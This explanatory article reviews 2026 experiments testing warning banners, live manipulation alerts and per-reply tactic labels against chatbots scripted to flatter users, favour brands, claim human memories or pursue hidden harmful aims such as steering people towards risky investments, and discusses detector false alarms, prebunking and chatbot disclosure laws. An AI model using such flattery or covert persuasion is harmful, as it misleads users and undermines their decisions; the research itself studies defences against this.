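Three experiments from 2026 tested such warnings and labels. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues put a fixed banner above a chatbot that flattered its users (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*). Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues had a separate program read each reply and raise an alert when it detected manipulation (*AI Watchdog*). Smith, Eslami and colleagues labelled each manipulative tactic and revealed the aim behind it (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*).

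| | Banner | AI Watchdog | DISARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,610 | 150 | 488 |
| What the chatbot did | Took the user's side in a real conflict | Mixed manipulative replies with helpful ones | Pursued a harmful hidden aim while giving advice |
| What people saw | A general warning about flattery | The suspected tactic and a question to think about | The tactic, the words that used it and the hidden aim |
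| When they saw it | Throughout the chat | After each suspicious reply | From the third reply onwards |
| What the researchers measured | Belief in being right, willingness to make amends | Whether people followed the chatbot's suggestions | Change in a belief |
| Result | No reliable change | 71.7% followed without alerts, 53.7% with them | 15.3 points of change without labels, 3.3 with them |

### A banner above a flattering chatbot

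Ibrahim and colleagues recruited people who had been in a real conflict, for example over leaving someone out. Each person discussed the conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner, and a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a banner with the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw the same warning and a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

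The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two fuller warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot and its perceived objectivity, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. At 0.11, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would have about a 53% chance of trusting the chatbot less than a randomly chosen person who didn't see it.

Neither warning reliably changed how strongly people believed they were right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The results are less clear-cut than Ibrahim and colleagues' conclusion that warnings change what people think of a sycophantic chatbot but not its influence on them. The fuller warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as they lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity (0.11). The researchers had chosen 0.15 in advance as the smallest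 effect that would matter, and their data don't rule out an effect of that size on this belief. The estimated effects on willingness to make amends were close to zero.

The experiment also had no group with a more candid chatbot, so it can't show how much influence a warning could have removed. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that sycophantic chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict.

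The warnings didn't change how much people felt understood and cared for, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may influence people through those feelings. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it flatters them.

### Why a general warning worked better in politics

A general warning gave people more protection in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In the study, 3,208 American participants discussed a political topic with an AI that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short warning that such models can have motives of their own, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

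The warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48%, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale. In the second of two studies, some people also learned which side the AI would argue, but this had no detectable further benefit.

The banner's vague wording therefore can't fully explain why it had so little effect. Whether the AI argues for or against what people already believe may matter more. The political AI usually argued against people's existing views, so they could resist it by keeping the opinion they already had. A flattering chatbot tells people they were right, which many already think, so resisting it means questioning their own account of what happened. A warning gives them a reason to discount the chatbot's praise, but not to think they were wrong.

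### An alert at the moment of manipulation

In the AI Watchdog experiment, people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a GPT-4o chatbot. The researchers scripted ten of its 28 replies to be manipulative. In these replies, the chatbot flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed to have human memories, introduced a topic nobody had raised or encouraged something risky. A separate AI model checked for manipulation. When it detected some, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the person to reconsider the exchange.

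There were five groups of 30 people. Anyone could also click a flag on a reply that they thought was manipulative.

| | Manipulative suggestions followed | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, then writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live alert that people had to answer in writing | 63.0% | 0.7% |

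Only the dismissible alert reduced compliance by more than chance would easily explain. Requiring a written reply had no detectable benefit, but the two alert groups didn't clearly differ from each other.

The clearest evidence that the alert helped comes from the choice of hotel. The chatbot warmly described a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got an alert they could dismiss.

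Other suggestions were not obviously bad. In the flattery replies, for example, the chatbot complimented the user's taste and then made an ordinary suggestion that might have been good. The 53.7% also covers only choices that followed manipulative replies. It doesn't show whether people became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones or just less willing to follow any.

### Naming the tactic and the hidden aim

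DISARM gave people much more detail. Participants chose a topic they were unsure about, such as managing money, and exchanged at least seven messages with a chatbot. The chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as nudging them towards high-risk decisions.

After the third reply, people in the DISARM group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. People could click on the reply to see the relevant words highlighted, along with the tactic's name, how it might work on them and the aim it might serve. Someone asking about an investment fund might see "this offer won't last" highlighted as an appeal to scarcity, possibly aimed at getting them to take more risk.

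People without these labels moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, while people with them moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. People with the labels also rated the chatbot as much less ethical and its advice as more biased.

Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags and explanations together, so they can't tell which part protected people. Participants also re-rated their belief just after the interface told them the chatbot was manipulating them, so some may have reported less change because they could guess what the researchers expected.

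### Labels from the chatbot's own plan

The DISARM labels were accurate because the chatbot supplied them. Before writing each reply, it had to choose at most one tactic and one hidden aim, and the interface displayed this plan. A company using a chatbot to manipulate its customers would be unlikely to disclose such plans, and a chatbot that had picked up a bias in training might not have one to display.

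A product for general use would have to detect manipulation from the text alone. Smith and colleagues tried this with 100 replies, which two of them labelled independently and an AI classifier labelled too. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two people each mark 20 of 100 replies as manipulative. If they chose at random, they would both mark about 4 replies and both leave about 64 unmarked, so they would agree on 68. If they agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If a classifier also marks 20 replies and agrees with one of these people on 70, kappa is only about 0.06, because they would agree on about 68 by chance.

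Agreement between the two researchers was moderate, ranging from 0.35 to 0.49. The classifier's agreement with them was barely better than chance, ranging from 0.01 to 0.11, and Smith and colleagues abandoned the classifier.

In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), human raters had a kappa of only 0.11 on sycophancy. This was partly because they marked it as present in most cases, and kappa can be low when one label is much more common than the other, since that raises the agreement expected by chance. They also disagreed about how much agreeableness was too much. Their kappa was 0.63 on tone policing, which has clearer signs.

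Manipulation was easier to recognise in the AI Watchdog experiment. Its two lead researchers labelled a sample of replies without seeing the script, and their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.78. But the experiment's chatbot followed blunt instructions, such as describing one hotel in several warm sentences and the other in one plain sentence. Smith and colleagues made their chatbot subtle after people in a pilot study saw through an earlier version.

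Probes for sycophancy might detect more than a classifier that sees only text, but outsiders can't use them on most commercial chatbots.

### Why most alerts could be false

Even a fairly good detector can raise mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 chatbot replies are manipulative, and a detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It would flag 16 manipulative replies and 98 others, so about 86% of its flags would be false alarms.

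| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not manipulative | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

share of flags that are correct = 16 ÷ 114 ≈ 14%

About six of every seven flags would be false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only 16 of the 980 honest replies, or 1.6%. A reader would also learn little from the absence of a flag, because 98% of all replies are honest and the figure rises only to 99.5% among unflagged replies.

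The AI Watchdog detector did better than this in the experiment because manipulation was so common there. In the group that could dismiss alerts, it missed an average of 1.3 of the ten scripted manipulative replies and flagged 4.1 of the other 18, so about two-thirds of its alerts were correct. With the same error rates but only 20 manipulative replies in 1,000, about 7% of its alerts would be correct. A few of the apparent false alarms may have been justified, since the chatbot occasionally manipulated people without being instructed to.

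The detector in the example would be more useful with a chatbot whose operator had a strong motive to steer people, such as a shopping assistant that earned commission. If 200 of the chatbot's 1,000 replies were manipulative, the detector would flag 160 of them and 80 honest ones, so two-thirds of the flags would be correct.

### Noticing influence and resisting it

People can resist manipulation without reporting it, and they sometimes go along with it even when they recognise it. In the AI Watchdog experiment, 80% of people flagged none of the manipulative replies. Those who could dismiss the alerts followed fewer suggestions than people without help, but they didn't flag significantly more replies or report more manipulation afterwards. But flagging is an imperfect measure of what they noticed, since they had little reason to flag a reply after an alert had already appeared.

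Recognizing manipulation didn't reliably protect people from it either. Across all the groups, people most often flagged replies in which the AI claimed human memories or feelings (14.0%), yet they followed 73.3% of the suggestions in those replies. They flagged only 4.0% of the flattering replies and followed 77.0% of the suggestions in them.

DISARM's labels lowered people's ratings of how ethical the chatbot was by 0.85 standard deviations, but their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. People became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs during the chat, with or without the labels.

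Smith and colleagues read all 1,927 messages from people who had the labels. In 40.5% of them, people carried on without resisting. They disputed the chatbot's arguments in 28.4% and challenged its motives in 4.6%. The more often people carried on, the further they tended to move towards the chatbot's aim, but those who did so most may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

Smith and colleagues also worry that such an interface could make people feel safe enough to continue a conversation they would do better to leave. Someone who learns that a chatbot is pushing them towards a risky fund has little to gain from arguing with it and could ask an independent adviser instead. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment couldn't show how many would have left.

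### Training people in advance

Another approach, which researchers now call "prebunking," is to teach people about manipulation before they encounter it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces this to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961. The idea is that exposure to a weak form of an argument helps people resist a stronger one later. In one field experiment, about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos about tactics such as emotional language and scapegoating.

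Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments in which this kind of training made people better at judging information without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies in which training helped people spot emotional manipulation, but didn't help them tell true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this work used posts and videos, which don't adapt to the reader as a chatbot can. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own experiment, people who had a briefing followed about 60% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% for people who had no help. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

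A more elaborate lesson had a clearer effect. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), one group played the part of a language model in training. They predicted words, imitated sample answers and chose the replies that would earn a reward, and saw how a model can learn to persuade. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 people then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or promoted a "featured" hotel.

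The lesson lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, with a wide uncertainty range of 4% to 65%. If half of the comparison group had been persuaded, a 42% reduction in odds would mean that about 37% of the trained group were.

Trained people were less likely to pay each of the three chatbots, including the one raising money for Save the Children, so training against persuasion can also reduce responses to honest requests. Among people who did pay, those with training gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause, which may mean they were telling the two apart.

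### Fatigue and general distrust

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research on computer security warnings which found that people tend to stop noticing a warning they see repeatedly, and that changing its appearance slows this decline. They also cite research which found that people ignore warnings more often when the warnings interrupt a task. In Smith and colleagues' pilot interviews, people thought repeated warnings could be burdensome, so the final version interrupted people only once.

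False alarms would probably make fatigue worse. Someone who used the detector in the first example on 20 replies a day would see about two flags a day, but only about one correct flag every three days. None of these experiments followed people beyond a single session, so the benefits could shrink with everyday use.

A standard disclaimer may even reassure some readers. One person surveyed for *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it. The survey had only 52 participants, so it can't show how common this reaction is.

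Warnings that people heed might also make them distrust honest advice, but Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust in generative AI. In the DISARM experiment, general trust in AI assistants fell in both groups, but by then everyone had learned that the chatbot had manipulated them. The belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests at heart fell further among people who had seen the labels.

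Survey questions about trust are a poor substitute for watching what people do with good advice. In all these warning experiments, the chatbot's answers were meant to influence or flatter people. A better test would also show the warnings to people using an honest chatbot and measure whether the acceptance gap widened.

### Laws that rely on disclosure

Many current rules require only the least informative kind of label, a statement that the chatbot is an AI. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found this requirement in all twelve US state laws on companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing, human-like relationships. Some of these laws require repeated reminders during long conversations. The table shows the status of the main rules in early December 2026.

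| Rule | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act, Article 50 | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Twelve US state laws on companion chatbots | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI, and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | In force in New York, California and Hawaii; nine more take effect in 2027 |
| California: SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Establish users' ages, or give everyone the protections meant for children | Signed on 10 September 2026 |
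| New York: S9051B | Keep flattery and other "unsafe" features out of companion chatbots' conversations with under-18s | Signed on 28 October 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

More rules may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, and regular disclosure is one of the provisions it tracks.

The evidence that such labels reduce a chatbot's influence is poor. Ibrahim and colleagues' basic banner had no detectable effect, and neither did the AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, though 97.8% of the people who saw that label remembered it. A label might still help someone who doesn't know they are talking to a machine. But UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which two researchers argue that constant reminders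 could add to the distress of people who are already isolated.

Disclosing the chatbot's instructions did reduce its influence, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a better model. Those rules require advertisers to name their sponsors and explain how they target people, but they don't cover chatbots. The researchers want any similar disclosure for chatbots to be binding and open to audit.

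Ibrahim and colleagues cited New York's new law, when it was still a bill, as an example of proposals to use warnings. As signed, it bans twelve kinds of chatbot feature for children, including flattery and claims to have emotions, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). California's law requires risk assessments and independent audits, according to the same report. These measures don't depend on a child noticing a warning and acting on it, but someone still has to decide what counts as flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which could make them hard to enforce. Human raters also struggle to agree on which replies are sycophantic.
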